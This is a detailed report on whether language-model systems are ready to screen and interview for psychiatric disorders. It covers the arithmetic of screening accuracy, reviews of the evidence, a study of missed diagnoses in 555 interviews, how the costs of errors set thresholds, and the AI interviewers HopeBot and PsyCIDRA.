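# AI systems for psychiatric screening and interviewing: what would have to be shown before clinical use

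## Psychiatric screening and interviewing by software, and how its errors are counted

Psychiatric screening by software uses a computer program to estimate, from what a person writes or says, whether that person may have a mental disorder. Early programs showed a standard questionnaire on a screen and added up the answers. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and can read or carry on an open conversation. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that psychiatry is an obvious place to try them because language carries most of the evidence in an assessment and is itself a symptom in some disorders, as with disorganised speech in psychosis. Some programs of this kind are already in use, including the intake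 chatbots of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression.

### What the clinician does

Screening is a brief check that sorts people not yet identified as ill into those who need a full assessment and those who probably do not. For depression, the usual instrument in general practice is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), which asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), giving a total between 0 and 27, and 10 or more normally counts as a positive screen. The nine symptoms are the criteria for major depression in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of diagnoses. A high score is still not a diagnosis, and in *The PHQ-9*, the paper that validated the questionnaire, Kroenke,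 Spitzer and Williams (2001) expected clinicians to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before diagnosing depression.

That further work belongs to the diagnostic interview, a conversation that gathers the evidence needed to decide whether someone meets the criteria for a disorder. The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) provides a script for it. According to the publisher's descriptions on the booksellers Blackwell's and AbeBooks, the script lists questions beside each DSM criterion, the interviewer rates the criterion present or absent, and the interviewer has to follow up a bare "yes" by drawing out examples and asking more questions until the answer is clear. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, says the interview takes 30 to 120 minutes. According to PhenX Toolkit's *Clinician-Administered Psychiatric Assessment*, an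 entry in a catalogue of research measures, only professionals who already have experience of diagnosing without a script should conduct it. The interviewer also has duties beyond measurement. According to a note at the start of the script, in American Psychiatric Publishing's *SCID-RV/NP (for DSM-5®)*, the clinician must assess any current suicidal thoughts thoroughly and take action if necessary.

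Researchers test a screening tool against a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as the right answer, which is usually made by a trained clinician. The SCID is often used for this and is a good but imperfect standard. *Kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A meta-analysis cited in *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* found kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 between SCID raters, depending on the disorder. Other studies that repeated the interview found values of 0.56 to 0.78.

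A screening tool's measured accuracy also depends on the interview used as the reference standard. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, liken a semi-structured interview such as the SCID to a guided conversation in which the interviewer may add questions and use judgement. In a fully structured interview, a lay person can read every question verbatim. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled 100 studies and found that the share of depressed people the PHQ-9 detected appeared a median of 21 percentage points higher when researchers judged it against semi-structured interviews than against fully structured ones.

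### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can conduct an interview, score the transcript, or summarise the interview for a clinician. Products often combine these tasks, but each can go wrong in different ways and needs different evidence.

In scoring, the model receives words that someone has already spoken or written and returns a number or a label. This report calls such software an AI screener. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used a model to extract signs of depression from 186 interview transcripts and then predicted each person's score on the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire without the item on suicidal thoughts. The predictions were off by an average of 2.9 points on a 24-point scale. That is close agreement for a research measure, but a three-point error can easily move someone across a threshold of 10.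 Totals can also hide mistakes that matter to a clinician who wants to know about one symptom, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored interviews with ten simulated patients on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which clinicians normally complete. Its totals were almost as reliable as the experts' (0.97 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but it reached perfect agreement on only 2 individual items, while the experts reached it on 11.

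An AI interviewer asks the questions itself. HopeBot, for example, delivers the PHQ-9 by text or voice and explains questions that the person finds unclear. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026, *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*) tried it with 132 adults in two countries. Unlike a transcript scorer, an AI interviewer can fail to collect evidence. If it does not ask about a past manic episode, or accepts a vague answer and moves on, the evidence never enters the transcript, and no later reader can recover it.

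When a model is used for summarising, it writes the record and a clinician makes the judgement. Leung and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for documentation and monitoring, and as low for every other mental health task they examined. In one study they included, invented content was uncommon in summaries of counselling sessions. In another, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries about as good as human ones, but the comparison covered only two cases. The errors to look for are omissions and confabulations, which are statements that the patient's words do not support. A summary that omits a remark about suicide misses a case, just as a falsely low score does, but the error will be counted only if someone compares the summary with the conversation.

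### Counting the errors

If 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, the base rate, or share of people with the condition, is 10%. Negeri and colleagues had a similar base rate in their data, in which 4,541 of 44,503 people had major depression. Compared with semi-structured interviews, they found that the PHQ-9 at its usual threshold had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, so the test would find 85 of the 100 depressed people and miss 15, the false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, so the test would clear 765 of the other 900 and wrongly flag 135.

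A patient or a doctor who has the result in hand wants a different number. The test has flagged 220 people, and 85 of them are ill, which makes 39%. This is the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Of the 780 people cleared, 765 are well, which gives a negative predictive value of 98%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 90% of the group were well to begin with. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The test is right for 850 of the 1,000 people, but a program that cleared everyone without assessing them would be right for 900.

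Sensitivity and specificity describe how the test treats the ill and the well separately, while the predictive values depend heavily on how many ill people there are to find. The same test gives these results in three groups of 1,000:

| Base rate | Cases found | Cases missed | Wrongly flagged | Flagged who are ill | Cleared who are well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 147 | 10% | 99.6% |
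| 10% | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% | 98% |
| 30% | 255 | 45 | 105 | 71% | 93% |

When a developer validates a screener in a specialist clinic and sells it for use in the general population, the relevant figures shift from the bottom row of this table towards the top. The screener may perform even worse than the calculation suggests, because sensitivity and specificity may also change with the kind of patient.

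Raising the threshold, the score at which the test flags a person, reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Kroenke and colleagues compared several thresholds in 580 patients whom a mental health professional had interviewed without seeing their scores. At a threshold of 9, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 84%. At 15, sensitivity was 68% and specificity 95%. In the group of 1,000 with 100 ill, the lower threshold would miss 5 people and wrongly flag 144; the higher one would miss 32 and wrongly flag 45. No calculation on the test itself can settle which is better, because that requires a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. This judgement may differ between mild depression and suicide risk.

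### The claims for and against deployment

The argument for deployment begins with people whom services do not reach, since a program is available at any hour. In *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026) report that 970 million people had mental disorders in 2019, that more than half of those with symptoms get no timely evaluation, and that the wait for a first psychiatric assessment can exceed 60 days in many European health systems. These figures establish a need, but whether a screener shortens a queue depends on what the service did before. Giving a SCID to each of the 220 flagged people in the example would take clinicians between 110 and 440 hours. A service that used to interview all 1,000 would save most of its interviewing time, while one that used to see only those who came forward would have a new waiting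 list.

Consistency is another attraction, since a program can be made to ask every question, including those a tired clinician may skip. Morales Gil and colleagues found high reliability in rule-based chatbots, which follow a fixed decision tree, but the statistic they report (Cronbach's alpha, above 0.85) measures how closely the items of a questionnaire are related, not whether the same person would get the same result twice. That has to be tested separately for a language model, because it composes its wording afresh each time.

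Advocates also hope that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a person. A fair test would compare what similar people disclose to each. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, instead asked 66 university students to rate a ChatGPT version of a short depression questionnaire and the ordinary form. The students liked the chatbot slightly better, giving it an average of 20.3 out of 25, compared with 19.5 for the form. It is still unknown whether they would have been franker with the chatbot than with a clinician.

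The most serious concern is a missed case, because a person whom the software clears may not be assessed again, and the consequences can range from a delayed appointment to death. Leung and colleagues noted that even when a model's overall performance was encouraging, its sensitivity was often less reassuring than its specificity. False positives also do harm. They lead to overdiagnosis when the follow-up assessment fails to correct them, and a hurried clinician who sees the software's positive result may not correct it. Health authorities disagree about whether screening for depression is worthwhile. Negeri and colleagues noted that, as of 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, while its Canadian and British counterparts did not. More accurate software would not by itself end that disagreement, because the benefit to patients also depends on what happens after a positive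 result.

Invented content is a concern mainly in summaries and in the explanations that accompany a model's scores. Testing for it requires checking the output against the transcript and counting the unsupported statements. This is slow, and a clinician who did it for every patient would lose the time the software was supposed to save.

Performance may also vary across groups of patients. Morales Gil and colleagues cite research in which tools for predicting depression ranked some depressed people as lower risk than healthier people from other demographic groups. Those tools used behavioural data from smartphones, so the finding suggests that AI interviewers could have the same problem but does not show that they do. Questionnaires can also perform unevenly. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found that, among primary care patients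 in Botswana, the PHQ-9 at its usual threshold had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 80% when compared with a brief structured interview. A single overall figure cannot show differences between groups, so a developer has to report sensitivity for each group, with enough ill people in each to estimate it reliably.

Finally, clinicians may accept the software's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Morales Gil and colleagues warn that overreliance could erode clinicians' skills or lead them to settle on a diagnosis too early. Automation bias could also weaken the usual reassurance that a human will review every result. Researchers can test that reassurance by giving clinicians outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch.

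### Two reviews of the evidence

The two large reviews of 2026 leave rather different impressions. Morales Gil and colleagues examined 18 studies and concluded that chatbots and related systems show "clinically relevant performance". They report sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.93 and specificity of 0.80 to 0.96 for language models that screened for depression and anxiety. The PHQ-9 questionnaire scores 0.85 on both measures, which is in the lower half of each range.

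The upper ends of those ranges, a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.96, match one study of diaries kept by 91 people, but they come from different versions of the model. The sensitivity is for GPT-3.5 without extra training, and the specificity is for a version that the researchers had trained further on the task. For the untrained version, the review gives a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.84, which implies a specificity of about 0.76, below the bottom of the stated range. Results are less even outside depression and anxiety. When ChatGPT-3.5 read women's accounts of childbirth for signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), it found 20% of the cases, or 24% after seeing a few examples. A separate classifier, trained on numerical representations of the same accounts, found 85%.

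The proportion of people in a sample who are ill also affects how many positive results are correct. One study in the review used the pattern of word meanings in speech to tell 50 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders from 50 healthy people, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 84%. About 84% of positive results in that sample would be correct. If the method performed equally well in a population where 1% of people had such a disorder, about 5% of positive results would be correct.

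Many studies do not compare the software with a diagnosis. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of depression screening from text or speech, and nine of them took a score on the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 as the right answer. A screener that reproduced the PHQ-9 perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% in such a study, but in the group of 1,000 it would still miss the 15 depressed people whom the questionnaire misses. Half of the ten studies also used the same collection of American research interviews, and most tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

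In a broader and more cautious review, Leung and colleagues found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis by general-purpose models without special training for psychiatry. Only eight were similar enough to combine. For GPT-4, the pooled sensitivity was 0.83 and the pooled specificity 0.77, from four estimates that mixed depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk. The prediction interval for GPT-4's sensitivity, the range within which a new study in a new setting would be expected to fall, ran from 0.02 to 1.00, so a hospital could learn almost nothing from the average about how many of its own patients the model would miss. Few of the studies tested recent models, so newer ones may well do better, but these data don't show by how much.

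Of the 29 studies, 14 were retrospective, 13 used vignettes and 2 were prospective. A vignette is a constructed case whose writer has already decided which facts matter, so the model does not have to deal with a patient who rambles, plays down symptoms, misunderstands the question or leaves halfway through. Retrospective studies run the model on existing material from real patients, such as interview transcripts, hospital notes and diaries. Where the material is an interview, a person chose the questions and followed up the answers, so the study can show how well the model scores a good interview but not whether it could have conducted one. Prospective studies use the model on new people as they arrive. Only this design can show how many people refuse or drop out, what they say to a machine and how often the system breaks down, all of which affect how many ill people a service would find.

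One of the two prospective studies used a model to rate the sentiment of short written answers and found that the ratings predicted changes in depressive symptoms, but it did not try to identify cases. This review's only prospective evidence on how many cases a general-purpose model finds therefore comes from the other study, by Jin and colleagues, which took place at a single centre in Zhengzhou, China, and included 28 depressed participants.

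The researchers had ChatGPT-4o ask 115 people ten fixed questions, score their free-text answers on the original questionnaire's scale, and compared the results with a psychiatrist's diagnoses. The chatbot identified 25 of the 28 depressed people and wrongly flagged 10 of the 87 others. With so few cases, the observed sensitivity of 89% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 73% to 96%. These results also use a threshold of 3, the threshold that worked best on these same participants. At the questionnaire's established threshold of 4, the chatbot would have missed 6 depressed people instead of 3. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* shows that thresholds chosen this way are unstable. Across 100 studies of the PHQ-9, with a median of 28 depressed people each, the "optimal" threshold ranged from 3 to 18.

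The centre had originally diagnosed depression in 49 people. The researchers reasonably excluded the 12 with severe depression because nobody had shown the tool to be safe for them. Another 2 could not use the keyboard, and 7 withdrew or lost the session to technical faults. Those who remained had a median PHQ-9 score of 6, well under the normal threshold of 10, and even at a threshold of 9 the PHQ-9 detected only a quarter of them. The chatbot outperformed the PHQ-9 in this sample, but the PHQ-9 did far worse here than it does in general practice.

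## Missed diagnoses in 555 clinical interviews, and what a missed case costs

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test than the one in Zhengzhou. They gave five language models transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults and compared the models' answers with diagnoses clinicians had made using the SCID. The participants came from studies of stressful events such as illness or trauma. Of these adults, 150 had an anxiety disorder (27%), 125 had PTSD (23%), 81 had major depression (15%), and 286, about half, had at least one current disorder.

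The models read a separate conversation, not the SCID interviews. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same data, describes this conversation in more detail. Interviewers asked five open questions, about the previous day, a difficult experience, how the person had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a happy one, and allowed up to three minutes for each answer. None of the questions was about symptoms, so the models had far less information than a clinician using the SCID.

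Each prompt covered one disorder. In the depression prompt, the researchers told the model it was assisting mental health professionals, asked for two or three sentences on whether the participant showed signs of depression, and then required a prediction of "Yes" or "No". They gave the models no example cases and did not train them for the task. Three of the five models were small ones from OpenAI, so larger or newer models may do better.

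### High accuracy, few cases found

The last row of this table gives the accuracy of a program that ignores the transcripts and gives everyone the commoner answer.

| Accuracy | Anxiety | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 78% | 73% | 59% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49% | 77% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72% | 86% | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68% | 85% | 79% | 65% |
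| Same answer for everyone | 73% | 85% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression, but it was only about one percentage point more accurate than a program that diagnoses no one. For anxiety, no model was as accurate as that program.

These figures do not show how many cases each model missed. The 2025 paper reports the sensitivity of GPT-4.1 Mini on the same interviews, where its accuracy was nearly the same as in 2026. The model found 23 of the 81 people with depression (28%) and 24 of the 125 with PTSD (19%). The accuracy figures imply that its specificity was about 96% for depression and 99% for PTSD. The 2025 prompt called for a prediction without an explanation, so sensitivity in the later test may have differed somewhat.

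A small version of LLaMA 3 made the opposite error in the 2025 test. It found 94% of the depressed people but cleared only about one in ten of the others. About 15% of the people it flagged were depressed, the same share as in the whole sample, so a positive result provided almost no information. Because the model flagged nearly everyone, it would not help a service decide whom to see, although Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models with high sensitivity could serve as early-warning tools even if they raised many false alarms.

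The abstract of the 2025 paper reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (sensitivity) for PTSD, but the two figures come from different models. The model with 89% accuracy found only 29% of the cases, and the one with 98% recall classified only 25% of the participants correctly. The authors also trained smaller models on part of the data. One of these found 11 of the 14 depressed people (79%) in the remaining interviews, with an overall accuracy of 64%, but 14 is too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

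For comparison, the 2025 paper cites a meta-analysis in which general practitioners recognised 47% of depression cases. Those doctors saw different patients and could ask them questions, so the gap between 47% and 28% is only a rough guide. *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023) also reports low sensitivity for PTSD. In clinical interviews, Google's Med-PaLM 2 identified 75% of depression cases and 30% of PTSD cases, with a specificity of 98% for PTSD.

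### Why the model cleared people who were ill

The 2026 paper's main claim is about why cases were missed. Zhu and colleagues took the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini had written before its predictions and counted three kinds of keywords: symptoms ("nightmares", "hopelessness"), impaired functioning ("struggling to work"), and protective circumstances (functioning, coping or having support). Among people who had the disorder according to the SCID, they then compared the explanations for those the model had flagged with the explanations for those it had missed.

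The authors conclude that the model often picked up the symptoms in cases it missed but discounted them when the person was also coping, functioning or supported. Its explanations for missed PTSD cases contained more symptom words than those for detected cases (an average of 6.3 against 4.7), whereas they should have contained fewer if it had simply overlooked the symptoms. Explanations for missed anxiety cases also contained more symptom words (4.2 against 3.5), as well as more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). In depression, the clear difference was that explanations for missed cases mentioned impairment less often (0.16 against 0.57). Across all participants, the model was less likely to answer "Yes" when its explanation contained more protective words, whatever the disorder.

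This would be a serious fault. The DSM generally requires that symptoms cause distress or impairment, and someone who holds down a job and has a loving family can still be in great distress. But the analysis doesn't establish that the model works this way, partly because of how it counts symptom words. The paper prints a sample explanation for a "No", which mentions the participant's family support and coping strategies and adds that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". A keyword search would find three symptoms in that phrase unless it also took account of the word "no". If the model lists the PTSD symptoms it failed to find, the missed cases would contain more symptom words, which is the pattern in the data. This would also explain why more symptom words made a "Yes" *less* likely for anxiety, depression and PTSD. The relationship ran in the expected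 direction only for "any disorder", which has no standard list of symptoms to rule out.

The comparison is also weak because every detected case received a "Yes" and every missed case a "No", so the counts may show only how the model justifies each answer. Zhu and colleagues warn against assuming that the explanations reflect how the model reached its prediction.

The evidence on protective circumstances is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The difference between missed and detected cases was statistically significant only for anxiety. For PTSD, the paper's clearest example, missed cases had 1.17 protective words and detected cases had 1.00, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some discounting for protective circumstances is also correct, because protective words were associated with the absence of a disorder on the SCID. For anxiety, that association was almost as strong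 as the one with the model's own answers.

The interview may explain some of the missed diagnoses, because it asked people how they had coped but never asked about their symptoms. One participant, a firefighter, described bad experiences on the job, then mentioned trusted people at work and a marriage. If such a person had nightmares and did not mention them, no reader of the transcript could have known.

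Researchers could test this claim directly by taking transcripts in which clinicians had marked clear symptoms, adding or removing passages about coping and support while changing nothing else, and counting how often the prediction changed. Until someone does this, discounting is a plausible explanation for some of the misses. It is unlikely to apply to all language models. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed 16 confident predictions that disagreed with the person's PHQ-9 score and criticized the model for, among other things, paying too little attention to protective factors.

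### Better results with cancer patients

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) obtained much better figures in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*. Psychiatrists at three hospitals interviewed 101 people with cancer and, during the interviews, rated 39 symptoms and related problems from 0 to 3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same items from the transcripts. When a score of 2 or 3 was counted as clinically significant, the models had a sensitivity of 83% to 88% and a specificity of 93% to 96%.

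These percentages refer to symptoms, whereas those from Kent State refer to people with a diagnosis. GPT-4o missed 106 of the psychiatrists' 743 significant ratings. Only 18 of the patients had a major depressive episode, and the study did not test whether the models' ratings would have identified those 18. The task was also easier because the psychiatrists had asked about the symptoms, and the models received the excerpt in which each symptom came up as well as the full transcript. Software in ordinary use would have no psychiatrist to mark the relevant passages.

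Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much this kind of help matters. They gave 110 people at an American university two interviews, one about symptoms of depression and one about their life history, and had models use each to predict the score on the first. Predictions from the symptom interview were nearly perfect, because the models were reading the answers that had produced the score, while predictions from the life history were weaker. But both sets of predictions agreed about equally well with the PHQ-9, which the researchers used as an independent check (a correlation of about 0.54). By this reasoning, the Korean study shows that a model can act as a second rater of an interview that a psychiatrist has already conducted. With the Kent State interviews, a model has the harder task of finding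 illness in a conversation about something else.

The Korean study gives better evidence about the causes of error, because a psychiatrist read the transcript for each disagreement. Between 29% and 39% of disagreements came from passages too ambiguous to settle. Among the clear misses, GPT-4o most often misapplied the criteria for severity (41 of 78), while the other two models mostly missed indirect signs of emotion (44 of 68 for Claude and 71 of 96 for Gemini). Overall, all three models overrated symptoms more often than they underrated them, even though the prompt told them to give a lower score when the evidence was unclear.

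### Race, sex and age

Zhu and colleagues compared White participants with all other participants as one group, because the separate racial groups were too small. All five models were less accurate for the non-White group on depression, by 3 to 8 percentage points. On anxiety, the gap was 8 to 15 points for four of the models, and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. Accuracy differed little on PTSD, and on "any disorder" some models did better for White participants and others for non-White participants. Zhu and colleagues call the variation modest and uneven, which is fair overall, though a 15-point gap on anxiety is not small.

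None of these figures show whether the models missed more cases in one group. A model that rates nearly everyone as healthy is right more often in whichever group has less illness, so a gap in accuracy can arise even when sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, and it can also hide a real difference. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was right about depression for 91% of the men and 82% of the women, which need not mean that it was biased against women. If 10% of the men and 20% of the women were depressed, and the model had the same sensitivity (28%) and specificity (96%) for both, its accuracy would be about 90% for men and 83% for women.

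Reporting sensitivity by group would answer the question, but this sample is too small for that. The 2025 paper's sample included 122 participants who were not White. At the average rate of depression, about 18 of them would have it. If a model found 9 of those 18, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. Only 40 participants were aged 65 or over.

Group comparisons can also depend on the choice of model. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) scored 189 interviews in 880 ways by combining 11 models with different prompts and scoring rules. Women in the sample reported slightly more depression than men, but 16% of the combinations reversed the difference.

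### The threshold that follows from the costs

A screener that gives a probability of illness needs a threshold, and the costs of the two errors determine where it should lie. Let *p* be the probability that a person is ill, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Clearing the person has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice when

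*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either error. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

In the 2025 test, GPT-4.1 Mini classified 515 people as not depressed, but 58 of them (11%) were depressed. If a service considers one missed case as bad as 20 unnecessary assessments, it would do better to assess everyone in the sample than to rely on the model's negative results. The same is true at any ratio above about 8 to 1.

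Suppose a screener with two possible settings is used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. Setting A misses 20 ill people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones. Setting B misses 5 and wrongly flags 270. The table shows the total harm from each setting's errors, with one false alarm counted as one unit.

| | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 12 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
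| Setting A | 20 | 90 | 190 | 330 | 490 |
| Setting B | 5 | 270 | 295 | 330 | 370 |

B misses 15 fewer cases than A but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula gives the same answer. B flags 195 more people than A, and 15 of them, or one in 13, are ill. One in 13 is the threshold when a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

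Real models differ by at least this much. Lin compared two models that ranked people by severity almost equally well. In a group of 100 people with 30 positive on the PHQ-8, one would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss 1. The second model is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The formula works only if the probabilities are right, meaning that about 5% of people with a score of 5% turn out to be ill. The Kent State models answered only "Yes" or "No", so there was no threshold to adjust. If a model does give a score, a clinic can adjust the threshold using its own data. When Lin set each threshold to catch at least 80% of the positive cases among 40 people with known results, the models caught 78% of the positive cases among the others. Corrections fitted to other data are less dependable. One that worked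 on the first set of interviews cut the share of people flagged in a second set from 51% to 23%, when 34% were positive.

### Harm to patients, and who should set the ratio

Besides having their care delayed, a patient who has described their difficulties and received a negative result may conclude that nothing is wrong or that asking again is pointless. A doctor who sees the result in the record may also take later complaints less seriously. Kim and colleagues point out that in cancer care, psychiatric distress is also associated with poorer adherence to treatment.

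A false alarm usually causes a well person some worry and leads to an unnecessary appointment, but overdiagnosis can also leave them taking a drug with side effects for an illness they do not have. Cancer patients are especially at risk because treatment can cause fatigue and loss of appetite that look like depression. False alarms also harm people who are ill. In a clinic with no spare appointments, the 180 extra false alarms under setting B would lengthen the wait for everyone, including the 95 people the screener had correctly found. The ratio for a given disorder can therefore vary between clinics, and one with a six-month queue may reasonably choose a lower ratio than one that can see people next week.

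Developers often decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms without saying so. Anyone who picks the model with the highest accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. A prompt can also change the weighting. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a screening system in which one component is instructed to "Maximize specificity" and look for protective evidence, which favours fewer false alarms over fewer misses. In Lin's experiments, telling the models to rate only symptoms that the person had explicitly reported reduced the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points.

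The service that uses the screener should decide, together with its patients, how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, because they bear most of the consequences. A practical way to reach a figure is to ask how many well people the service would be willing to assess to find one more who is ill. Patients, clinicians and managers will probably give different answers, and it would be better to discuss this before deployment than to leave it to the wording of a prompt. The developer should report misses and false alarms at several thresholds so that the service can choose one.

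A miss matters less when a clinician sees every patient anyway. In the meta-analysis above, general practitioners recognised 47% of depression cases. If clinicians caught the same share of the cases the software missed, a miss would matter about half as much. A ratio of 20 to 1 would fall to about 10.5 to 1, and setting A would become the better choice. The two settings would break even if clinicians caught only 40% of the missed cases.

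Clinicians may not catch the cases a model misses. These could well be the same people a busy doctor misses, such as those who function well and play down their symptoms. Automation bias could add to the problem. A false alarm also does little harm when the patient already has an appointment, so clinician review changes both sides of the comparison between missed cases and false alarms. A service that buys a screener so that clinicians need not see the people it clears can't rely on them to catch missed cases.

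## AI systems that conduct the interview themselves

The models that read the 555 interviews worked from questions that researchers had written, whereas an AI interviewer chooses its own. If it leaves out a question that matters, the transcript won't contain the answer, and a psychiatrist who checks the transcript may agree with the model's wrong conclusion.

An AI interviewer can miss an illness because it does not ask about a symptom, because the person does not disclose it, or because the system misjudges the answer. A transcript reliably shows only misjudged answers. To find the other errors, researchers need information from outside the conversation. They can have a clinician interview the same person again, using a structured interview such as the SCID. They can also test the system on a simulated patient, a language model playing a person whose history the researchers set in advance,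 and check whether the system finds what is in that history. The studies below used simulated patients, questionnaires or expert readings of the record. None had a clinician interview the person again.

### A fixed questionnaire, typed or spoken

The simplest way to keep an AI interviewer from skipping a question is to give it a fixed list. HopeBot uses GPT-4o to ask the nine PHQ-9 questions in order, ask again when an answer is vague ("maybe sometimes?"), and sort each reply into one of the four standard categories. An ordinary program then adds up the score, though the model can still put an answer in the wrong category. Everyone in the final sample answered all nine questions.

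Guo and colleagues had volunteers complete the PHQ-9 alone and then with the chatbot HopeBot in the same session. The two totals were identical for 45% of people and the median difference was one point, although 28% moved into a neighbouring severity category. Some volunteers may have repeated answers they remembered. No clinician assessed them, so the study shows that the chatbot can reproduce the questionnaire but not how well it detects depression.

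About 70% of the volunteers preferred HopeBot to filling in the form alone, often because it explained the questions, and 87% said they would use it again or recommend it. Slightly more than half preferred typing, which they found more private and practical, while 41% preferred speaking. Some complained about generic advice, a mechanical voice and slow or inaccurate speech recognition. When people described intense distress, HopeBot often repeated that it was not a licensed psychologist.

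These opinions may not carry over to patients. About 70% of the volunteers had minimal or mild symptoms, and only 26 of the 132 had ever used professional mental health services. Those 26 found the advice less helpful and were less willing to recommend the chatbot. A session also took about 25 minutes, while the form takes two or three. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone who struggles with forms, but for most people the chatbot would give nearly the same score as the form.

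### Free-form interviews with PsyCIDRA

A depression questionnaire can detect only the disorders it covers. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tested PsyCIDRA, a system that has no set questions and can explore any disorder. It consists of two agents, language models that can decide when to use their tools.

The interviewer agent keeps a private notepad of the evidence so far, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses and the next one to three questions. It can consult 60 short guides written by experts, including one on guarded patients that recommends asking shorter questions and respecting refusals. It can also look up disorders in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. If there is urgent danger, it can use a tool that stops the interview, displays a fixed referral message and flags the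 session for human review.

The diagnostic agent reads only the finished transcript. It marks each finding as present, denied, unclear or not assessed, ranks the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and gives up to three final diagnoses, or none. The "not assessed" label partly solves the problem of missed questions. In one report on a simulated patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the agent noted that the interview had not covered substance use. A clinician could then ask about it, but the report lists only the gaps that the agent checks for.

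The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with direct prompting, which gave the same model the same two tasks without the tools or detailed guidance. Both versions interviewed in Persian, with at most 16 exchanges per person.

For the first tests, the researchers built simulated patients from psychiatric records. A model expanded each record into a life story and a list of facts, each with a rule for disclosure. The patient might volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic came up, reveal it only in answer to a direct question, or hold it back at first. Two psychology experts interviewed patients built from 30 records and rated their quality at an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for a model that played the patient from the record alone. The more elaborate patients disclosed too much in 3 interviews, compared with 11 for the simpler ones.

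The researchers then recruited adult volunteers in Iran and analysed 101 interviews, 49 with PsyCIDRA's interviewer and 52 with direct prompting. Two psychologists read every transcript without knowing which version had produced it or the diagnostic agent's result. They rated each interview and decided separately whether the transcript supported a diagnosis, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

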